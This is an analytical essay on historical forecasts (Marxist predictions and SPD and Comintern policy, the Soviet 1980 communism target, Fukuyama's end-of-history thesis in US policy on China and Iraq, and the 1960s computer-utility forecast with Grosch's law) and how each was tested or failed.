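The two sides also disagreed over tax records. In *Concentration of Wealth*, a chapter of *Woman and Socialism*, the SPD's leader August Bebel called it "an economic law" that wealth gathers in fewer hands, and cited the income tax in Saxony. Bernstein found in the Saxon figures that the number of people with incomes above £2,700 had risen from 238 in 1879 to 886 in 1894, whereas Marx had expected a "constantly diminishing number" of magnates. But this top group had also grown faster than any other, as would happen if inequality were rising (though a general rise in incomes could produce the same pattern). The figures could therefore count against Marx's prediction about the number of magnates and still support his view that the gap between rich and poor would grow.

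### How the forecast fared

Bartels and colleagues revisited the dispute with data on 544 Prussian counties. To separate the effects of growing industrial capital from changes that merely happened at the same time, they used each county's distance from coal-bearing rock. Counties near coal had industrialized early, so from 1895 capital grew faster in counties farther away. The rock was also unlikely to affect incomes or votes except through industry.

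As Marx's followers had predicted, inequality rose more where capital grew faster. For each additional percentage point of annual capital growth, the richest 1 percent's share of income rose by about 0.7 points more, and the share going to owners of capital by about 0.9 points more. Firms also got larger almost everywhere, but they didn't grow more where capital accumulated faster, so accumulation does not seem to have been the reason. This result is less certain because the census counted each workshop of a large company separately.

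The political part of the forecast did badly. Day laborers' wages rose by 22 percent in the countryside and 16 percent in towns between 1892 and 1901, and other estimates also show real wages rising, so workers were not sinking into misery. Faster capital accumulation did not increase the SPD's vote. The party gained more where trade union membership grew, as Bernstein would have expected, though Bartels and colleagues don't claim to have proved that unions caused the gains.

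Marx and Engels were more accurate in forecasting that crises would recur. Severe slumps began in 1873, 1907, 1929 and 2008, and Hilferding was right that cartels would not prevent them. He was too hopeful in thinking that the growing size of banks made panics less likely, since the Danatbank, one of Germany's largest, collapsed in July 1931. But contrary to the *Manifesto*'s forecast, crises did not keep getting worse. No later American slump has been as deep and long as the one that began in 1929, partly because governments learned to rescue banks and to spend more when private demand falls. Hardly anyone in 1848 could have known how to do this, so it is a good example of new knowledge making a forecast wrong.

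Marx's reasoning also implied that revolution would come in the countries where industry was most concentrated, but the first lasting communist government took power in Russia, where most people were peasants.

### Waiting for capitalism to fall

The Erfurt Programme opened by declaring that economic development led "by natural necessity" to the ruin of small businesses. At the congress that adopted it, Bebel told delegates that bourgeois society was working so hard at its own downfall that they only had to wait to pick up the power falling from its hands. Kautsky put this attitude in its best-known form in 1893, when he called the SPD a revolutionary party but not a party that makes revolutions. He thought socialists could no more start the revolution at will than their opponents could prevent it.

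While it waited, the SPD recruited members, published newspapers and campaigned so well that by 1912 it was the largest party in the Reichstag, the national parliament. But the forecast led it to reject some policies. In 1895 a party commission proposed measures to help small farmers. Kautsky objected that the party should not prop up a doomed form of property, and the congress in Breslau voted the proposal down. That year's census showed that peasant farms were not declining. A party that expected them to last would have had a much better reason to compete for their owners' votes.

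Bernstein warned that if workers waited for capital to abolish the middle classes, they "might really have a long nap". He wanted the party to work for reforms through unions and parliament. Kautsky replied in 1898 that if the number of capitalists was really increasing, socialists would never reach their goal. This consequence explains why the SPD found Bernstein's figures so unwelcome, but it is not evidence against them. By 1899 Kautsky had retreated a little, conceding that nobody could calculate from statistics when a society would be ripe for socialism, because that also depended on class struggle.

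Popper thought much of what went wrong in Central Europe resulted from this habit of waiting. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* he wrote that the leaders of workers' parties did not know what to do when they had the chance to govern after the First World War, and waited for "the promised suicide of capitalism". He had watched the Austrian socialists closely, and in his memoirs he called their leaders' policy well-intended but suicidal. He thought they had given their enemies a reason to arm by repeatedly talking about using force when they were not ready to use it. In March 1933 Chancellor Engelbert Dollfuss shut down the Austrian parliament, and the party did not call the general strike it had threatened. Some of its members took up arms in February 1934. The army defeated them within days, and Dollfuss banned the party.

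Popper also objected on moral grounds. *Popper Falsifies Marx* (1984), a teaching handout hostile to him, reprints his account of leaving the communists in 1919, after a violent clash between workers and police in Vienna. He had come to think it arrogant to be so sure of a doctrine that one felt obliged to risk other people's lives for it.

Historians give other reasons for the waiting. The Austrian leader Otto Bauer later admitted that his party should have fought in March 1933, and explained that it had wanted to spare the country a civil war. Unemployment was also so high that a strike might have failed, and Mussolini was supporting Dollfuss. In Germany before 1914, the emperor appointed the chancellor, so the SPD could not have taken office by winning an election, and it risked losing its large organization if it tried anything else. The historian Dieter Groh stressed these constraints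 when he described the party's "revolutionary" waiting. Such a party might have waited whatever it believed about history, but its beliefs let it count the waiting as progress and gave it little reason to prepare for governing.

### Fighting the Social Democrats first

The communists who split from the Social Democrats after 1917 did not intend to wait. They belonged to the Communist International, or Comintern, which Moscow controlled. As Jordan recounts, Stalin forecast in 1927 that new economic crises, revolutionary upheavals and wars were near. The Comintern's 1928 congress turned this forecast into policy, announcing that capitalism had entered a "third period" since the war, in which its contradictions would bring it down.

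The Comintern reasoned that if revolution was near, the main obstacle was whatever kept workers loyal to parliament, which in Germany was the Social Democratic Party (SPD). It therefore called Social Democrats "social fascists" and told the German Communist Party (KPD) to treat them as the chief enemy. In 1931 the KPD joined the Nazis and other nationalists in backing a failed referendum to bring down the SPD-led government of Prussia, the largest German state.

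By then the crash of 1929 seemed to have proved Stalin right. Jordan would call this a lucky guess, since no known law implied that there would be a crash, let alone that workers would respond to it with a revolution. Many voters turned to the Nazis instead. In the election of November 6, 1932, the results for the three largest parties were:

| Party | Share of the vote |
|---|---|
| Nazis | 33.1% |
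| SPD | 20.4% |
| KPD | 16.9% |

The SPD and KPD together had 37.3 percent of the vote, more than the Nazis but well short of a majority. The KPD had its best result ever, and the Nazis had lost two million votes since July, so the communists had some reason to feel confident. Twelve weeks later President Paul von Hindenburg made Hitler chancellor. Within six months Hitler's government had arrested thousands of communists, destroyed the trade unions and banned the SPD.

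On April 1, 1933, with much of the KPD's leadership already in prison, the Comintern's executive declared that the Nazi dictatorship was speeding up the revolution because it destroyed workers' illusions about democracy and freed them from the SPD's influence. Popper described the same reasoning in *The Open Society*, writing that communists had not fought the fascist seizure of power because they thought fascism would be brief and would bring the revolution closer. The Comintern did not officially give up the policy until 1935, when it called for alliances against fascism.

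The forecast was only one reason for the split. Historians point out that attacking moderates helped Stalin defeat his rival Nikolai Bukharin, and that Moscow disliked the SPD's friendliness toward France and Britain. German communists also resented the SPD because troops serving an SPD-led government had murdered their leaders Rosa Luxemburg and Karl Liebknecht in 1919, and police under an SPD chief had killed about thirty people in Berlin in May 1929. The SPD distrusted the KPD just as much. Conservative politicians talked Hindenburg into appointing Hitler, and a united left might not have stopped them. But the forecast made the split much harder to repair, because a party that expects its enemy's victory to be brief and to help its own cause has little reason to compromise to prevent it.

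### Communism by 1980

Bukharin had argued that Marxists could predict the direction of social change but not its speed, so they could not give dates. In October 1961 the Soviet Communist Party, under Nikita Khrushchev, nevertheless set two dates in its new program. The program promised that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States in production per person by 1970, and that by 1980 it would have built the "material and technical basis" of communism, with enough of everything to make housing and public transport free. It also promised that the present generation would live under communism.

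Anyone could check this forecast, and it failed. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Soviet output per person in 1970 was little more than a third of the American level. Khrushchev's successor, Leonid Brezhnev, announced that the country had reached "developed socialism", a long stage that the 1961 program had not mentioned. A revised program in 1986 dropped the dates, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

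The race with America had done damage even before 1961. In 1957 Khrushchev promised to overtake the United States in meat, milk and butter within a few years. Aleksei Larionov, the party chief in the Ryazan region, then pledged to triple the region's meat deliveries in a single year, 1959. Officials met the target by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding stock and by buying meat from other regions. Deliveries collapsed the next year, and Larionov killed himself. Soviet planning rewarded false reports even when nobody mentioned communism, so the forecast was not the only cause. But it had become a target that officials were afraid to miss, so they produced the evidence that it was coming true.

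### Did Marx claim a law of history?

Marx's defenders can quote him against this way of thinking. In an 1877 letter to a Russian journal, he objected to a critic who had turned his sketch of Western Europe into a theory of the path every people must follow. He pointed to ancient Rome, where peasants also lost their land while others grew rich, but became an idle crowd instead of wage workers. Similar events had led to different results in different surroundings. In 1881 the Russian revolutionary Vera Zasulich asked him whether Russia's village communes were bound to disappear. Marx answered that the inevitability he had described applied only to Western Europe, and that the communes could be the basis of Russia's renewal if they were protected from the forces attacking them.

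This is very close to imagining conditions under which a favorite trend would fail, as Popper wanted historicists to do. But both letters are about how peasants lose their land, and so about how capitalism begins, and Marx did not withdraw his claim about how it ends. The letters also had little chance to influence his early followers. Engels found the first, unsent, after Marx's death, and the second remained unpublished until the 1920s.

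Marcuse doubted that Popper's opponents existed. Popper had attacked "holists", who want to study or control society as a whole, and suggested that some of them might escape his objections by denying the validity of logic. Marcuse replied that he did not know who these people might be. His doubt was reasonable, since Popper admitted to constructing arguments for historicism that, as far as he knew, no historicist had put forward. *Popper Falsifies Marx* contains a related complaint, that prediction was a by-product of Marx's work and not its aim. But Popper had real opponents on inevitability, since Bebel and Kautsky believed in it and put it in their party's program. Marcuse also thought that Popper's case was fundamentally political, which may be true but does not affect whether small firms were disappearing.

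In *Positivism And Marxism In Sociology*, the American Marxist George Novack replied to Popper that Marxist forecasts are conditional. His best example is Leon Trotsky, who warned from exile after 1929 that the German republic could not survive. Trotsky predicted that either the workers' parties would adopt the right policies and win, or Hitler would win, crush the labor movement and attack the Soviet Union. He criticized both the SPD and the KPD, and his warning about Hitler proved correct.

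Trotsky's case shows that a Marxist could make useful conditional predictions. It also shows how little the general theory settled, since Trotsky and Stalin shared most of it yet gave German workers opposite advice. Novack went beyond conditional predictions. He compared capitalism to a person, whose death is avoidable on any given day but inevitable in the long run. But we know that people die because billions have died and biologists can explain why, and there is no comparable record for economic systems. Novack also wrote that the overthrow of capitalism was already "an accomplished fact in countries on three continents", and the countries he had in mind included the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. Both have since broken up, and the states that replaced them have largely returned to private ownership.

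The philosopher G. A. Cohen tried to explain why anyone would fight for something inevitable. He argued in the 1980s that Marxists thought the revolution would come because of what people, being rational, were bound to do, not regardless of what they did. An army can be strong enough that its victory is certain, but it will still win only because its soldiers fight.

Cohen's argument removes the apparent contradiction between believing the revolution is inevitable and working for it. It also weakens the case for a confident forecast, because predicting workers' choices requires evidence about what they want and what else they could do. A worker who expects enough others to fight may stay at home and still enjoy the result, a problem Cohen himself discussed. Workers must also prefer revolution to the alternatives. In Western Europe they increasingly had the vote, unions that could win strikes,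 and rising wages, and most settled for reform.

Cohen later gave up the forecast. In *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), he wrote that Marx's working class had been at once the majority, the producers of society's wealth, the exploited and the needy, and that no single group now fitted all four descriptions. He also regretted that Marxists, believing equality was inevitable, had made little effort to explain why it was worth having.

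## The end of history as a forecast and as a guide to policy

Marx expected the contest between social systems to end in communism. Fukuyama (1989), then a US State Department official, argued in *End of History* that it was ending in liberal democracy instead. A few months before the Berlin Wall fell, he wrote that the world might be witnessing "the end point of mankind's ideological evolution".

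Francis Fukuyama used "history" to mean a contest between ideas about how to organize society. Liberalism had faced two serious rivals in the twentieth century. Fascism lost its appeal when its wars ended in ruin for Germany and Japan. Communism was losing its appeal because Soviet and Chinese leaders were themselves abandoning its principles. Fukuyama found no successor to either. Islam offered a theocratic state, but he thought few non-Muslims would want one. Most nationalist movements had no program beyond independence from some other people.

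Fukuyama's claim about the end of history is narrower than its reputation suggests. He thought societies had to stop claiming to represent a higher form of society than liberalism, but they did not all have to become successful liberal societies. He thought Russia and China were unlikely to become liberal in the foreseeable future, and expected terrorism and ethnic violence to continue and perhaps get worse.

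He took the idea from the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, whom Popper had attacked at length in *The Open Society*, and from Alexandre Kojève, a Russian émigré who lectured on Hegel in Paris in the 1930s. Fukuyama (1989), in *Have We Reached the End of History?*, an earlier version of the essay, explained that Hegel had declared history over in 1806, when Napoleon defeated Prussia at Jena. Hegel saw this as a victory for the ideals of the French Revolution. Kojève still agreed after two world wars. In his view, people after 1806 still had to abolish slavery and give women the vote, but nobody could improve on the principles of liberty and equality. He believed this so firmly that he gave up teaching philosophy and became an official of the European Economic Community.

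Fukuyama also took from Hegel the view that ideas drive material change. He pointed out that the defects of planned economies had been obvious for thirty or forty years, yet China and the Soviet Union moved away from planning only in the 1980s. He concluded that their leaders had changed their minds without being forced to by material conditions.

### Science and the desire for recognition

In *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992), Fukuyama gave history two motors. One is modern natural science, which he thought pushes economies toward a single form:

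1. Scientific knowledge accumulates and people rarely lose it, so it gives history a direction.
2. States with modern technology can defeat states without it. Rulers who want to stay independent have to adopt the technology, along with the schools, factories and bureaucracies it requires, as Japan did in the nineteenth century.
3. Advanced economies become too complex for central planners to run, so countries that want to keep up turn to markets.

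Fukuyama did not think science alone would make a country democratic, since authoritarian countries with market economies had often grown quickly. He also used history's other motor, the struggle for recognition, to explain democracy. Hegel thought people want others to acknowledge their worth and will risk their lives for it. A master gets recognition only from slaves, whose opinion he doesn't value, and the slaves get none. In a liberal democracy, citizens recognize one another as equals by granting one another the same rights. This would explain why South Koreans demanded free elections in 1987, when their economy was booming under military rule.

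Popper and Fukuyama both started from the fact that growing knowledge changes history, but Popper concluded that nobody can predict where history is going, while Fukuyama concluded that it has a direction. Popper's objection does not refute the first two steps of Fukuyama's argument, because they require only that science will keep growing. The third step depends on what scientists discover. Central planning failed partly because no office could gather and process enough information. A forecaster in 1992 could not know whether later technology would ease that problem, or whether new inventions would help citizens more than the police.

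Fukuyama came to accept a version of this objection. In 1999 he wrote that history could not end while science continued, because biotechnology might alter human nature, including the desires that had made liberal democracy satisfying. Three years later, in *Our Posthuman Future*, he called this the one criticism of his thesis that he could not refute.

Even in 1989, Fukuyama did not treat the end of history as necessarily permanent. He expected it to be dull, with people solving technical problems and shopping, and he ended the essay by suggesting that "centuries of boredom" might get history started again.

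### China and the World Trade Organization

In March 2000, President Bill Clinton used a similar idea to argue for a trade bill. In *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies* (Clinton, 2000), he asked Congress to give China permanent normal trading status. China was about to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets rules for trade among its members, and American exporters would benefit fully only if Congress agreed. Much of the speech was about these benefits, such as Chinese tariffs falling by half or more within five years. But CFR Education's *Primary Sources from Post-Cold War Engagement with China* calls the speech the clearest statement of Clinton's theory that economic integration would lead to political liberalization.

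Clinton said that the Chinese government, which had been most people's employer, landlord and newspaper publisher, would have fewer ways to control them as state firms shrank. People who could start companies would demand a greater say in politics. In the city of Shenyang, where state factories were closing and residents had protested, the authorities had already allowed limited local elections, although the party still chose the candidates. Clinton expected the internet to speed all this up, and compared Chinese efforts to control it to nailing Jell-O to a wall.

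Clinton then said that in a knowledge economy, new ideas in business and more political power for citizens would "inevitably go hand in hand", even if some people disliked it. He surrounded this claim of inevitability with more cautious ones, saying that China would choose its own path and that WTO membership did not guarantee political reform. A week earlier, in *President Clinton March 1 Remarks on China WTO/NTR Debate* (Clinton, 2000), he had asked whether anyone knew what China would be like in twenty years, and answered, "Of course we don't."

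Clinton did not mention Fukuyama, who had rejected "materialist determinism", the view that liberal economics inevitably produces liberal politics. Yet in the same essay Fukuyama wrote that political liberalism was following economic liberalism in Asia "with seeming inevitability". He also predicted that the student protests then under way in Beijing were only the beginning of pressure that would "inevitably" mount. The army crushed the protests in June 1989, about when the essay appeared. Fukuyama's wording gave readers some reason to overlook his disclaimer and call him a determinist.

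Congress passed the bill, and China joined the WTO in December 2001. China's output per person has more than quadrupled since then. In *Freedom in the World 2026*, an annual survey by the American nonprofit Freedom House, China scores 9 out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties. Its score for media freedom fell to 0 out of 4 in 2018, after Xi Jinping's government tightened censorship with increasingly sophisticated technology. Clinton had assumed the internet would be harder to control than newspapers. Chinese engineers learned to filter it and use it to watch people, and hardly anyone in 2000 foresaw how well this would work.

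Part of Clinton's mechanism may still be sound. Freedom House recorded nearly 1,400 protests and other acts of dissent in China in the third quarter of 2025, 45 percent more than a year earlier. Many Chinese people therefore seem to want a greater say, but their government has been able to refuse it. Clinton's more modest claim, that China would move further toward freedom inside the WTO than outside it, is nearly impossible to check because nobody can observe how China would have developed had it not joined.

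### Pushing history along

Two years later, the White House published a new National Security Strategy. In its introduction, President George W. Bush wrote that the struggles of the twentieth century had left "a single sustainable model for national success: freedom, democracy, and free enterprise". He added that in the new century only nations committed to human rights and to political and economic freedom could assure their future prosperity. In his view, China's leaders were learning that economic freedom creates wealth, and would in time find that political freedom was the only source of national greatness.

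China is so far a very large counterexample to the claim about prosperity, which has the form of a law. The claim about greatness includes no date by which China's leaders will discover it, so no delay can refute it.

The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, expecting to replace Saddam Hussein's dictatorship with a democracy. By 2006 Iraq was close to civil war. In *After Neoconservatism*, Fukuyama (2006) broke with the neoconservatives, the writers and officials who had pressed hardest for the war. He described his earlier book, *The End of History and the Last Man*, as "a kind of Marxist argument" for a long process of social evolution that ends in liberal democracy. Borrowing a comparison from the political scientist Ken Jowitt, he said that neoconservatives such as William Kristol and Robert Kagan were, by contrast, Leninists, because they thought that power and will could push history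 along.

Fukuyama traced their mistake to the way the Cold War ended. Communist governments in Eastern Europe had fallen so easily that some people came to expect every dictatorship to collapse after a small push, and democracy to return as a "default condition". He cites the journalist George Packer, who wrote that the Pentagon planned to cut its forces in Iraq to about 25,000 by the end of the first summer. Popper warned of this error when he said that historicists forget the conditions behind a trend. Iraq largely lacked the conditions present in Eastern Europe, where many governments had depended on Soviet support and fell when Mikhail Gorbachev withdrew it, and where several countries had had elected parliaments in the past.

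Neoconservatives should have been well prepared to see the problem. In the 1960s and 1970s, many of them had argued in the journal *The Public Interest* that ambitious social programs have unintended consequences. Popper had argued for small reforms over grand ones for much the same reason.

Fukuyama himself signed open letters in 1998 and 2001 calling for Saddam Hussein's removal, though he opposed the war by the time it began. His forecast was only one cause of the invasion, and the attacks of September 11, 2001 and false intelligence about Iraqi weapons probably mattered more. The belief that democracy is the default condition of societies explains the poor planning for the aftermath better than it explains the decision to invade.

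### Counting democracies

Fukuyama's thesis is about ideas, but most people have tested it by asking whether democracy has spread. Two surveys published in March 2026 give different impressions.

Freedom House scores each of 195 countries out of 100 on 25 questions and uses the totals to rate them Free, Partly Free or Not Free. In each of the last twenty years, more countries have lost points than gained them. In 2025, 54 declined and 35 improved. But 88 countries are rated Free, one more than in 2005 and more than twice as many as in 1973. The main change has been among the 59 countries rated Partly Free in 2005, of which 19 have become Not Free and only nine are now Free.

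The share of the world's people living in Free countries fell much further, from 46 percent to 21 percent, according to Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026). Most of that drop came when Freedom House moved India, which has about 18 percent of the world's population, from Free to Partly Free in its assessment for 2020.

The V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg asks thousands of experts about hundreds of features of each political system and combines their answers in a statistical model. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies, though the number of democracies could be from 74 to 95 because some countries are close to the line. Fifty years ago there were 36 democracies, and the number peaked at 95 in 2016. The report finds that 44 countries are becoming more autocratic and 18 more democratic.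 It classifies Iraq as an autocracy, more than twenty years after the invasion.

Whether the world is more democratic than when Fukuyama wrote depends on how one averages. Nord and colleagues calculate the world's average score for liberal democracy in four ways:

| How the average treats countries | When the world was last at its 2025 level | Compared with 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Every country counts equally | 1995 | Higher |
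| By population | 1978 | Lower |
| By territory | 1989 | About the same |
| By size of economy | More than 50 years ago | Lower |

Fukuyama can't easily use the first row to defend his view. He wrote that it mattered very little what people in Albania or Burkina Faso thought, because he was interested in ideas that influenced large states. By that standard, the relevant averages are the ones that give more weight to India, China and the United States, and those averages have fallen.

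Both surveys depend on judgment. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that less subjective measures, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, show little sign of a global decline in democracy, and that experts may simply have become more pessimistic. Defenders of the surveys reply that modern autocrats keep holding elections but make them unfair in ways such measures miss. Even if Little and Meng are right, democracy has not spread since the early 2000s.

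### What would count as falsifying it

The popular version of the thesis was that democracy would keep spreading and that partly democratic countries would become fully democratic. If this was a forecast for the first quarter of the twenty-first century, it is fair to call it "falsified". Freedom House says that the record of the Partly Free countries disproves predictions of this kind from the early 2000s. But twenty bad years can't refute the prediction that democracy will eventually prevail.

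Established democracies have lasted better. Of the 87 countries rated Free in 2005, 76 stayed Free throughout the next twenty years and 11 lost the status at some point. Free status is therefore stable, but not an absorbing state. If the same proportion lost it every twenty years and no countries regained or newly gained it, about half of the 87 would still be Free after a century.

Some of Fukuyama's predictions about events also did badly. He thought war between large states was becoming less likely, and found it "curious" that anyone should expect post-communist Russia to return to the foreign policy of the czars. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. But he had also warned that Russian ultranationalists believed passionately in their cause and that fascism might still have a future there.

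His usual defense is that the thesis concerned ideals. Liberalism had won "in the realm of ideas", though its victory in the material world was still incomplete. So a coup in Burkina Faso, or even a hundred coups, would not refute him. That would take a rival ideal that attracted people around the world, as communism once did. China's system is the obvious candidate. In 2017 Xi said that it offered a new option to countries that wanted to develop quickly and stay independent. Four years later, however, his government published a paper describing it as a democracy that works, which makes it a less clear rival to democracy.

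Many other autocrats pay similar respect to the ideal. Freedom House notes that most of them now hold regular elections and invite friendly foreign observers to approve the results. This is weak evidence for Fukuyama, since the Soviet Union also held elections while it was liberalism's main rival.

Nobody has falsified the claim that liberal democracy lacked a serious rival as an ideal in 1989, and it may well have been true. The claim that liberal democracy will never have one is harder to support, because political ideas are inventions too, and as hard to foresee as scientific ones. Fukuyama admitted that it was "impossible to rule out the sudden appearance of new ideologies". When Hegel declared history over in 1806, he could not have known about fascism or Leninism, whose followers together later governed a large part of the world.

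Fukuyama has revised the argument several times. In his 2006 essay he wrote that people at first want to live in a modern, prosperous society, and that satisfying this desire "tends to drive demands for political participation". A critic in Azure, an Israeli quarterly, noticed that he now presented the thesis as one about modernization and materialism rather than democracy and idealism. This was a reversal, since he had complained about materialist explanations in 1989. The revised thesis also relies mostly on science and prosperity, which the 1992 book had said were not enough to produce democracy.

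The new version has the advantage of being testable. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi compared countries between 1950 and 1990 and found that democracies rarely collapsed once they were rich, but that dictatorships did not become more likely to democratize as they developed. Other political scientists have disputed the second finding. Either way, the claim that a tendency holds in some conditions is much weaker than the claim that mankind has a destination. In 2017 Fukuyama conceded that twenty-five years earlier he had no theory of how democracies could go backward.

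The policy claims are the easiest to judge because politicians made them about particular countries. Innovation in China has not come with political empowerment, so Clinton's "inevitably" was wrong for the period in which Congress could expect results. The belief that Iraq would become a stable democracy soon after the invasion proved wrong within a year or two. Neither failure refutes the thesis about ideals, which did not cover trade bills or invasions.

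But a forecast that is safe from such failures can't guide policy either. Kojève counted two world wars as steps in the spread of liberal principles, and it is hard to think of an event he could not have counted in the same way. Congress could not have used his view to predict whether admitting China to the WTO would make China freer by 2020. The thesis had authority in Washington because it seemed to predict events, so people who defend it by saying it concerns ideals rather than events have to give up that authority.

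Fukuyama has sometimes made forecasts that could more easily be proved wrong. In 2014 he called China's system the most serious challenge to liberal democracy, and wrote that if he had to bet on whether the United States and Europe would look more like China politically in fifty years (by 2064), or the other way around, he would choose the second without hesitation.

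## The 1960s forecast that computing would become a central utility

Nobody can settle Fukuyama's bet before 2064, but a 1960s forecast about computers has had sixty years to come true. Many engineers, executives and officials expected businesses to stop buying their own computers. They thought businesses and households would instead draw computing power from a few enormous machines, as they drew electricity from power stations. People called the supplier a computer utility.

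### Why one big machine looked cheaper

Part of the case came from Herbert Grosch, an American computer scientist. The Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025) reprints the passage from 1953 in which he proposed that a machine has to be a hundred times as fast to do a calculation ten times as cheaply. Selwyn (1970), in *Economies of Scale in Computer Use*, a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gives the usual form of what became known as Grosch's law:

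computing power = C × (system cost)²

C is a constant that depends on the state of technology. If C is 1, a machine that costs 1 has 1 unit of power, and a machine that costs 4 has 16. Four buyers who each have 1 to spend can therefore share the larger machine and get 4 units each, instead of the 1 unit each would get from a small machine.

More generally, if n buyers each pay 1, their machine has n² units of power and each buyer gets n. Each new buyer gives all the others more power, so the formula, taken literally, implies that the whole world should share one computer.

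Time-sharing made it practical in the early 1960s for many people to share a computer, which switched between them so quickly that each seemed to have it to themselves. Time magazine described new systems from General Electric and Control Data that could link as many as 500 distant customers to one machine, as part of a trend toward selling computing "much as a utility sells light or gas".

### The computer utility

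The best-known forecast is probably in Greenberger (1964), *The Computers of Tomorrow*, an article in *The Atlantic*. Martin Greenberger, who taught at MIT, argued from fixed costs and didn't mention Grosch's law. Nobody can store computation, so a utility would need enough expensive machines for its busiest hours. It would also need huge programs to run the service, and every competitor would have to write its own. Greenberger thought this might justify a regulated monopoly. If private companies ran the industry instead, it would "probably" be "dominated by one or two firms of giant proportions".

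Greenberger was more careful than most forecasters. He pointed out that electricity is the same for everyone, while users guide a computation as it runs, and that the overhead of time-sharing could multiply the cost of computation several times. He predicted that by 2000 a computing utility's service might be as common as the telephone, "barring unforeseen obstacles". But that condition was broad enough to excuse almost any failure, and it gave readers no idea what to watch for.

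Douglas Parkhill, a Canadian technologist, wrote a book about the idea in 1966, *The Challenge of the Computer Utility*. History of Information credits him with foreseeing much of today's cloud computing, including a supply of computing that expands with demand and seems unlimited to the user. Parkhill considered public, private, government and community utilities, so he wasn't predicting a single owner.

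According to *History of Computer Communications*, the economist Manley Irwin wrote in 1966 that data centers were expected to sell computing power to the public within a decade. The management writer Peter Drucker went further in a 1967 piece excerpted in *Peter Drucker on Managing Moron Computers and the Information Utility (1967)* (2016). He thought that in twenty years a typical large company would be about as likely to have its own computer as its own steam-generating plant.

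Businesses acted on these expectations. According to *History of Computer Communications*, General Electric projected that 75 percent of all computers would support time-sharing by 1970. *Business Week* expected time-sharing sales to grow from $20 million in 1968 to $2.5 billion in five years. A 1971 industry guide, *All About Computer Time Sharing Services*, describes time-sharing in 1968 as "the darling of Wall Street" and says that everybody seemed to be trying to get into it. An economic squeeze began in 1969, and the systems had proved extremely hard to build.

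Regulators also took the idea seriously. In November 1966 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, opened an inquiry into the links between computing and communications. One question in the debate that followed was whether computing was a natural monopoly, an industry in which one large supplier can serve everyone more cheaply than several small ones. John Stuart Mill had argued in 1848 that London's gas and water supplies fit this description, and that competition in such industries inevitably gives way to monopoly. Governments often grant one company in such an industry an exclusive franchise and limit its profits.

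Selwyn looked for evidence that computing worked this way. In data on 1,039 federal computer installations, he found that when the rent for the hardware doubled, total operating expenses rose by only about 70 percent. He also studied nearly 10,000 computers in manufacturing. In industries where the average plant was twice as large, the average computer was only about 35 percent more powerful. He inferred that companies with small plants were buying larger computers than they needed because large machines were such good value. That evidence is weaker, because a plant twice the size may not need twice the computing. He concluded that the most efficient computer might be larger than any then in use.

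Yet most of the computers companies had installed were fairly small. Selwyn gave several reasons. Managers wanted control of their own machine and worried about letting outsiders hold their data. Programs written for one machine usually wouldn't run on another, and sharing required extra hardware, software and telephone lines. He therefore thought it was too early to regulate computing as a utility, and in 1971 the FCC decided not to. If it had granted a monopoly, the holder would have had a strong reason to resist the small computers that came next, and the forecast might have helped bring about what it predicted.

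### A processor on one chip

Intel released the first commercial microprocessor, a computer's central processor on a single chip, in November 1971. It had designed the chip for a Japanese maker of desk calculators. Chip factories make many copies at once, so the more processors Intel and its rivals sold, the less each one cost. Economies of scale now came from making millions of identical chips rather than from building one huge computer.

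Suppose a machine that costs 1 has 1 unit of power and a machine that costs 4 has 16. A new chip then raises the small machine's power to 25 units, while the large machine's stays the same. Four small machines now provide 100 units for the price of the large one. C can rise in Grosch's formula as technology improves, but the argument for sharing works only if C is the same for large and small machines on sale at the same time. The microprocessor raised C far more for small machines than for large ones.

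Some of this was foreseeable. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for at least a decade. He wrote that such chips would lead to home computers, "or at least terminals connected to a central computer". Even Moore, an expert on chips, left open whether better ones would lead people to own computers or to share them, and the utility forecast depended on which they did.

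At first the forecasters seemed to be right. *Economic Perspectives on the History of the Computer Time-Sharing Industry, 1965-1985* (Campbell-Kelly and Garcia-Swartz, 2008) shows that time-sharing was a major part of the computer services industry until the early 1980s, when the personal computer began to make it obsolete. By 1987, the year in Drucker's forecast, a typical large company owned more computers than ever, many of them on employees' desks.

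### How much of a law was it?

Grosch described where his line came from in a column reprinted as Computerwoche's *Grosch's Law Revisited*. In 1949 or 1950 he had plotted a few points on scrap paper, including ones for tables of logarithms, desk calculators, punched-card machines and the early electronic computer ENIAC. The costs of the one-off machines were "the wildest kind of guesswork".

He wrote that the line then fitted for decades, partly because manufacturers used it to set their prices, so that it became "a self-fulfilling prophecy". This is a serious problem for testing the law, because researchers had data on what buyers paid for computers but not on what it cost to design and build them. If manufacturers charged twice as much for a machine with four times the power because of Grosch's law, prices would fit the law whatever the machines cost to make. Selwyn noticed this problem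 but thought there were enough competing suppliers to make it minor. That seems too optimistic, since IBM sold about 70 percent of American computers in the 1960s.

Early tests were encouraging for Grosch's law. Kenneth Knight, who had collected data on computers from 1944 onward, estimated that power rose with cost to the power of 2.5 for scientific work and 3.1 for commercial work, where Grosch had proposed 2. On Knight's figures, a machine that cost 4 times as much would have 32 or about 74 times the power, instead of 16. But The Shape of Code reanalyzed Knight's data for 1953 to 1961 and found that the result depends on the method. Fitting one model to all the years together, as Knight did, gives a figure close to Grosch's, but fitting the years separately does not.

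Later researchers also had to consider small business computers and microcomputers. In 1979, *Price/performance patterns of U. S. computer systems* rejected single measures such as Grosch's law as "so oversimplified as to be meaningless". It found a stable market for large computers, with predictable prices, and an unstable one for small business machines. Ein-Dor (1985), in *Grosch's law re-revisited*, sorted computers by size and power and found that the law seemed to hold within each group but not between groups. A company could therefore still use the law to choose between two mainframes (the large central computers of the time), but not to choose between a mainframe and a roomful of microcomputers, which was the choice that decided whether computing became a utility.

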